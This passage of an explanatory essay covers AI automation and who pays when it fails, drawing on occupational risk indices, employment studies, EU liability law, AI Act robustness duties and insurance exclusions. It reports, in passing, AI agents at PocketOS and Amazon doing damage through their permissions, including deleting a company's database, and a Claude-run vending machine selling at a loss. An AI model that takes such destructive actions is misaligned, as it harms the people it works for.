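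| Low exposure to language models | Housekeeping cleaners (1.76), bartenders (1.42) | Wind turbine technicians (4.76), taxi drivers |

Workers are most likely to lose their jobs where exposure to AI is high and mistakes are minor, because a system can then fail more often than the worker and still save the employer money. A bookkeeper's wrong entry is usually caught when someone compares the accounts with the bank statement. But the damage a mistake does depends on what the system can do as well as on the job title. A web developer's agent can do serious damage if it has permission to delete a live database.

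In occupations where exposure to AI is high and mistakes are serious, both workers and the people who depend on them can be at risk. Showing that a new model fails rarely enough can take tens of thousands of trials, which few pharmacies or law firms could run. These employers are more likely to keep a person to check the output, which saves some jobs but protects the public only if that person catches the errors.

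Claims adjusters are harder to classify because, as in the welfare cases, a mistake can do serious harm without costing the employer much. Wrongly rejecting a claim can ruin a family whose house has burned down, but it saves the insurer money unless the family appeals.

Cleaners and bartenders do mainly physical work, so language models affect them little, and mistakes in these jobs rarely do lasting harm. Better robots could increase the jobs' exposure to AI without changing how much harm a mistake does.

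Most exposure measures consider only language models, so a low score is least reassuring where mistakes are serious. Yu found that heavy truck drivers are below the median on both exposure measures, yet Waymo's cars already do similar work by driving taxi passengers. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) cites a study of what AI could learn through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. That study found high exposure in monitoring and control jobs, such as gas plant operators and railroad conductors, which measures based on language models overlook. Power plant operators do similar work, and their consequence-of-error rating is 4.54. Air traffic controllers also spend much of their time monitoring, so their exposure probably depends on the kind of AI being considered.

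Mistakes can also be costly in occupations with good working conditions. Yu compared exposure to AI with 21 O*NET ratings of dull, dirty or dangerous conditions in 754 occupations, and found that more exposed occupations generally have better conditions. Most of this association disappears after adjusting for physical demands, which suggests that it largely reflects the difference between desk work and manual work. The danger ratings cover only danger to the worker, and a pharmacist who works in a clean, safe room can still kill a patient with the wrong dose.

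### A model that combines exposure with risk

An occupation's average rating hides large differences between its tasks. Some of a pharmacist's mistakes are trivial, such as ordering too many paper bags. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) therefore scored 2,087 separate work activities and combined the scores into an index for each of 923 occupations.

Each activity got a feasibility score from 0 to 3 for how readily current AI could do it, and a risk score from 1 to 5 for how bad a failure would be. A risk of 1 means something like a typing error, 4 means a lawsuit or major safety incident, and 5 means a threat to life, the loss of a licence or bankruptcy. Gao and Huang then chose an automation value for each combination of the two scores.

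| Feasibility | Risk 1–2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: a language model can do it alone | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2: it needs tools such as web search | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1: it needs links to older systems or hardware | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0: it needs a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task that combines several activities gets the lowest of their values. If AI could easily do four of a task's five activities but the fifth is life-threatening, the task scores 0, though the average would be 0.8. Taking the lowest value makes sense if the task can't be finished without the fifth activity, but automating the other four might still save most of the worker's time. The occupation's index is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance.

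Only 41 of the 923 occupations (4.4%) scored 0.6 or more. Data scientists scored highest, at 0.71, followed by editors at about 0.70. The top 15 also include data entry keyers, receptionists and creative writers. Another 408 occupations scored between 0.3 and 0.6, and 474 scored below 0.3. Cement masons, dishwashers and oral surgeons all scored 0.

Gao and Huang acknowledge that they built in the limits on risky work, so these results are not a discovery that dangerous jobs are safe from automation. The scores of 0 also have different causes. Dishwashers presumably score 0 because a language model can't wash dishes, since their mistakes do little harm. For an oral surgeon, either the physical work or the danger could produce the score.

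Gao and Huang took care not to penalise risk twice when they combined the scores, but risk still seems to enter their model twice. Their instructions for scoring feasibility give 0 to activities that involve "critical moral and legal final decisions", even if AI could technically produce the decision. The same activities may then also receive a high risk score.

Gao and Huang scored the activities with four small language models released in 2024, compressed to run on two consumer graphics cards. They asked 31 experts to check 100 of the activities. The models and experts agreed well about feasibility but less well about risk. On the 34 activities where the models disagreed most with one another, their average risk score was 2.51, compared with 2.86 from experts in law, personnel and management. Gao and Huang kept the models' scores for the activities the experts had not checked.

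The models also scored each activity without reference to its occupation. Recording information therefore gets the same risk score whether the record is a drink order or a patient's allergy, so the scores miss much of the difference between occupations that they should capture.

Gao and Huang's ranking of occupations hardly changed when they made the limits stricter or looser. But the looser version they describe relaxes the limits only at risk levels 3 and 4, so it doesn't test the assumption that nobody will automate life-threatening work.

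That assumption conflicts with the break-even rule, which treats costly failures as a reason to automate if the system has fewer of them than the worker. Waymo removed the driver from its taxis even though crashes can kill people. The index covers language models and agents, not driving software, but the same reasoning applies. An AI system that made fewer dosing errors than pharmacists would be most useful for the most dangerous drugs. Gao and Huang's limits are a reasonable guess about how employers treat AI that they don't trust, and the limits should loosen as evidence of reliability improves.

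### Failure rates for five occupations

Neither O*NET nor Gao and Huang's index includes the rate at which AI fails. Bauer sets a failure rate for each of five occupations in the model of professional skill discussed earlier, along with the chance that someone could later prove the failure and its cause. The last two columns are calculated from Bauer's values, assuming that nobody corrects the AI and that a failure loses the full value at stake.

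| Occupation | AI failure rate | Chance of proving a failure | Value at stake per case | Unprovable failures per 100 cases | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 30% | 80% | €5,000 | 6 | €1,500 |
| Legal research | 25% | 50% | €12,500 | 12.5 | €3,125 |
| Radiology | 10% | 70% | €15,000 | 3 | €1,500 |
| Audit | 20% | 85% | €15,000 | 3 | €3,000 |
| Social work | 35% | 25% | €40,000 | 26 | €14,000 |

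On these values, AI fails three times as often in software as in radiology, but the expected loss is the same because three times as much is at stake in each radiology case. AI fails less often in legal research than in software, but it produces about twice as many failures that nobody could prove. Social work is the worst on every measure. Records may show what a social worker did, but it is hard to prove that a particular decision led to a child being harmed.

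These numbers help show how the quantities interact, but they are not suited to deciding whether to automate a job. Bauer chose them as rough orders of magnitude rather than estimating them from a common test. The software rate comes largely from older studies of security flaws in AI-written code, and the legal rate from the 2024 test of research tools, which deliberately asked difficult questions. The values at stake may be far too low for some cases, since a missed cancer can be fatal.

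Even a failure that is easy to prove may not be caught in time. Once a tumour has grown for a year, a hospital may easily prove that software missed it. The break-even rule depends on how many errors people catch in time, which varies with how the employer organises the work.

### What has happened to jobs

So far, highly exposed occupations have not lost jobs across the board. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, examined American employment and wages from 2019 to 2024. Both grew overall in the occupations where people could make the most use of Microsoft Copilot. The paper also compared occupations that an influential 2017 study had classed as at low, moderate or high risk of computerisation. Employment did worse in the moderate-risk and high-risk groups than in the low-risk group, but wages rose in all three.

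This is good evidence that exposure does not quickly lead to job losses. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because employment in the exposed occupations might have grown faster without AI. The period also ended before companies had much experience with agents that work on their own.

Young workers may be doing worse than these totals suggest. In 2025, economists at Stanford used payroll records to compare workers in occupations with different exposure to AI. Bauer reports that they found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, and a fall of roughly 20% among young software developers. Steele and Cruz describe declines of up to 13%, concentrated in occupations where AI can complete tasks instead of assisting with them.

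AI may not be the main cause of the fall in entry-level employment. Steele and Cruz cite a study of job postings and new hires in four countries from 2017 to 2025, which found that remote work explains the fall better than AI does. Training a beginner is harder when everyone works from home. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do remotely tend to be jobs that AI can do, with a correlation of 0.7.

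Company records are more encouraging, though they also have problems. Steele and Cruz describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms in which those that spent the most on AI increased their staff by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level jobs. These firms spent an average of only $33 a month per employee. Steele and Cruz doubt that such small sums caused so much hiring, and it seems more likely that growing firms were also more willing to buy AI tools.

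### Have costly mistakes slowed adoption?

These employment figures compare occupations by exposure to AI but don't measure how serious a mistake in each would be. Evidence about how people use AI comes a little closer to showing which occupations combine the two.

Lee and colleagues collected about 888,000 files from GitHub in which people had written instructions for AI agents. They compared these with nearly 18,000 O*NET task descriptions to see which occupations' tasks people were handing to agents. Better-paid occupations had more matching instructions among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fewer among those that require a master's degree or more, which technical feasibility alone would not predict. The same pattern appeared in a separate collection of agent instructions.

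Costly mistakes could explain this, since many highly paid professionals make decisions about people's health, money or legal rights. But Lee and colleagues suggest that the work may instead be hard to describe in advance, or that professionals may be free to decide when to write their methods down. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Also, most people who publish such files are technically skilled early adopters, and a published file doesn't show that anyone relies on it at work.

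Singulariki combines O*NET's consequence-of-error ratings with records of Claude conversations. In occupations rated at least 3, people worked with Claude in 41% of conversations and handed it the task in 29%. The page has no matching figures for lower-rated occupations, so we can't tell whether people are more careful when mistakes are more serious.

The 12 occupations that Singulariki lists individually don't show a clear pattern either. Across all 12, the correlation between the rating for mistakes and the share of conversations that involved working with the AI is only about 0.24, and without pharmacists it is about −0.26. That share was 74% for pharmacists and 40% for interpreters and translators, whose mistakes have a rating of 3.6. This comparison fits the idea that people keep more control when more is at stake. The conversations come from ordinary Claude accounts, so they leave out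 companies that connect AI directly to their own software, where one would expect the most automation.

A better test would compare occupations with similar exposure, pay and education but different consequence-of-error ratings. If the risk of serious mistakes slows adoption, employers would let AI act without approval less often in occupations with higher ratings. Researchers would need records of who, if anyone, approved each action. Counting how many people use AI would not distinguish a pharmacist who asks it a question from a pharmacy that lets it fill prescriptions without approval.

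The cases in earlier sections suggest that the risk of serious harm slows automation only in some circumstances. The Swedish hospitals kept at least one radiologist on every scan, but Australia's welfare department automated debts that could devastate people. One difference is that the department could collect money from its mistakes for years before it had to pay any back. A high consequence-of-error rating probably protects people less when the employer expects someone else to bear the loss.

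## Who pays when automated work fails

Employers who can leave losses with customers will automate too much. At the refund desk, the system saves $4 a case and each failure costs $800, so an employer who bears the whole loss breaks even at an extra failure rate of 0.5%. If customers bear 90% of the loss, each failure costs the employer only $80, and the break-even rate rises to 5%.

| Extra failure rate | Employer's gain per case | Customers' loss per case | Net result for everyone |
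|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $3.60 | $3.60 | $0 |
| 1% | $3.20 | $7.20 | −$4 |
| 5% | $0 | $36.00 | −$36 |

This employer also has less reason to check the system's work. In the first section's example, a check that caught 90% of errors cut the total cost from $10.00 to $2.59 a case. An employer that bears 10% of the loss pays $1.00 a case without the check and $1.69 with it. The check would save the employer money only if it bore more than about 18% of the loss.

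### Four ways to return the loss

The law has several ways to make companies pay for losses caused by the systems they make or use. Details vary by country, but an injured person generally has to prove the following.

| Route | What the injured person must prove | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information from a company's system | The company failed to take reasonable care, and the person reasonably relied on the information and lost money | The company using the system |
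| Professional negligence | The work fell below a competent professional's standard and caused the loss | The professional, their firm or its insurer |
| Product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm | The maker or importer |
| Recall or suspended permit | Nothing, but a regulator must find a safety problem | The maker or operator, which pays for repairs or loses business |

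Air Canada had to compensate a passenger by the first route. Professionals also remain responsible for work they hand to AI, but their clients may find it hard to recover a loss. Affable Avenue lost its trademark case after its lawyer cited invented decisions. To recover damages from the lawyer, it would usually have to prove that a careful lawyer would have got it a better result. If its defence was weak, it might recover little. Court penalties usually don't compensate the client, because the money goes to the court or the other side.

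A patient whose cancer was missed by both the software and the radiologist may find it hard to show that the radiologist was at fault. In the Nottingham experiment, the typical reader using AI missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed, so a radiologist who misses one may have done no worse than a competent colleague would.

Recalls and suspended permits, such as California's freeway ban, can prevent further injuries without a lawsuit, but they don't compensate people already hurt.

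Even a firm that pays every successful claim in full bears only part of the loss if some victims can't prove their case. If clients can prove only half of the failures, as Bauer assumes for legal research, a firm could bear the full loss by promising to pay double for each proven failure. But courts in common-law countries, particularly the United States, may treat such a promise as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. Bauer instead proposes that firms keep better logs and audit trails so that clients can prove more of the failures.

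### The EU's new rules on defective software

Product liability is strict, meaning the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends it to software, including AI. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. Products released earlier stay under a 1985 directive written for physical goods.

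A cyclist hit by a driverless car still has to prove a defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

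A maker is still liable for a fault that arrived in a later update, as Waymo's school bus fault did, if the maker controlled that update. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). But the maker doesn't have to pay if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence would probably fail for a blind spot that known testing methods could have found, even if the maker never used them.

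The directive covers injuries and damage to private property or data, and only individuals can claim, not companies. It doesn't cover bad career advice from a chatbot, an example given in Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*. It would therefore help someone hit by a robotaxi, but not the Air Canada passenger, who lost only money, or PocketOS, a company that lost business data.

It also makes the maker liable, rather than an employer who chose to let the software work unsupervised, unless that employer substantially modified the software. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). Claims against employers therefore still depend mainly on national law.

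Each EU country must also pass its own law to apply the product liability directive, and many will probably be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

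### What the AI Act requires on robustness

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent failures before anyone is hurt. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets welfare benefits. Under Article 15, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Makers must state how accurate a system is and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Under the article, they can do this with measures such as backups and fail-safe plans.

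*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act defines robustness too narrowly because it concentrates on technical faults. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine, sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. No component had broken, so a backup copy would probably have made the same mistakes. Another common safeguard, withholding an answer when the system's confidence is low, does not prevent confident mistakes like KataGo's.

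This criticism applies more to the suggested remedies than to the duty itself. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that Article 15 could require resilience where several agents interact. The article's cybersecurity rules also cover inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes. Regulators could therefore interpret robustness fairly broadly.

A bigger gap may be that the Act requires little of employers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, an employer's only duties relevant to performance are to monitor the system and keep logs. Yet employers often decide what an agent has permission to do, and those permissions determined how much damage the agents at PocketOS and Amazon could cause.

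In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as welfare decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. The delay may also weaken the new liability rules, because until the duties apply, an injured person probably can't use a breach of Article 15 to make a court presume a defect.

### Why insurers are limiting cover

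A court can order a company to pay more than it has. If a firm with $500,000 causes $10 million of damage and has no insurance, its victims will get at most 5% of their losses. The firm also has little financial reason to prevent a loss that large, because it can't lose more than it owns.

Many ordinary policies still cover AI losses. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says that general or product liability insurance often covers accidents involving autonomous vehicles. But in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of these, *Exclusion* (2025), removes product liability cover for injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The definition of generative AI includes any system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", according to Independent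 Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This clearly includes chatbots and coding agents, but it is less clear whether it includes driving software.

Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude more claims. WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The coverage gap*, an aicentral newsletter article that draws partly on the Financial Times. AIG also sought permission for exclusions but said it had no plans to use them.

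Other insurers sell cover for AI errors, but with low limits. Munich Re offers up to $50 million (Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*), about a ninth of what Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes. Some cyber insurers now explicitly cover AI, but a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim (Infosecurity Magazine, *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, 2026). These policies also tend to be written for attacks by intruders, so they may not pay when a company's own agent deletes its database using a valid password.

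Correlated failures are especially hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If instead all the companies use the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for all of them at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. If keeping $10 billion available costs 8% a year, the reserve alone costs the insurer $800 million a year, eight times its average claims.

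An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 related claims caused by one AI provider. Some insurers exclude this kind of widespread failure, so a company can buy AI insurance and still not be covered for the failure most likely to bankrupt its AI provider as well.

Some industry officials want the American government to cover the largest losses. Victims would then be more likely to be compensated, but taxpayers would bear losses that makers and employers had caused. Unless the government charged more to insure riskier systems, companies would again have too little reason to make their systems safe.

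### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that the person protects the technology and its maker rather than the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude had to take over without warning. Elish argues that blaming the pilots draws attention away from how the system left them unprepared.

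One argument for making somebody responsible is that otherwise nobody will check. At the Illinois law firm that filed a brief citing an invented case, each lawyer seems to have left the checking to someone else. Naming one lawyer to confirm every citation would probably have prevented the error, because each check takes about a minute and that lawyer could have refused to file the brief.

Making a person responsible for checking automated work is much less effective if they can't check it properly. Suppose a caseworker must approve 200 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She has time to check only 48 properly. Threatening to dismiss her for mistakes may change which 48 she chooses, but she still won't have time for the other 152. Even when a radiologist has enough time, the AI's answer may sway their judgment.

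The employer decides how many cases a reviewer gets, how much training she has and whether she can stop the system, so it makes sense to name a reviewer but make the employer pay for the losses. Making employers pay could also help clients choose a firm. Bauer argues that a promise to pay for failures costs a firm less if its staff can catch the AI's errors, so the promise is evidence of competence.

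### Could strict liability delay safer systems?

Companies often object that stricter liability makes products more expensive. At a hearing described in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a representative of Germany's chambers of industry and commerce warned that the draft product liability law could raise prices and harm the country's competitiveness. If a product is safer than the worker it replaces, a higher price could also lead to more injuries by discouraging companies from buying it.

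Suppose a taxi firm's drivers injure 100 people a year, at a cost of $100,000 each, and driverless cars would injure only 20. If defects caused all 20 injuries, the maker would owe $2 million, and it would receive nothing for the 80 injuries it prevented. With human drivers, the taxi firm pays only when an injured person can prove that the driver was careless. If 15 of the 100 can prove this, the firm owes $1.5 million. The safer cars would then cost more in compensation, and the firm may keep its drivers.

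But this happens only because most of the people injured by human drivers get nothing. If more than 20 of them received compensation, the driverless cars would have the lower bill. Making it easier to claim against the taxi firm would be fairer than making it harder to claim against the maker. Strict liability also gives a maker a reason to keep improving its cars after they are safer than human drivers. If Waymo had to pay only when its cars did worse than an average driver, it would have less financial reason to fix a rare fault such as passing stopped school buses.

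The objection is stronger for a system that is only slightly safer. If driverless cars would injure 90 people where the taxi firm's drivers would injure 100, the maker would pay less than the firm only if more than 90 of the firm's victims received compensation. A government that wanted such cars on the road sooner could pay the maker for each injury its cars prevent, while still holding it liable for those they cause. The government would need a benchmark for human drivers that the maker had not designed.
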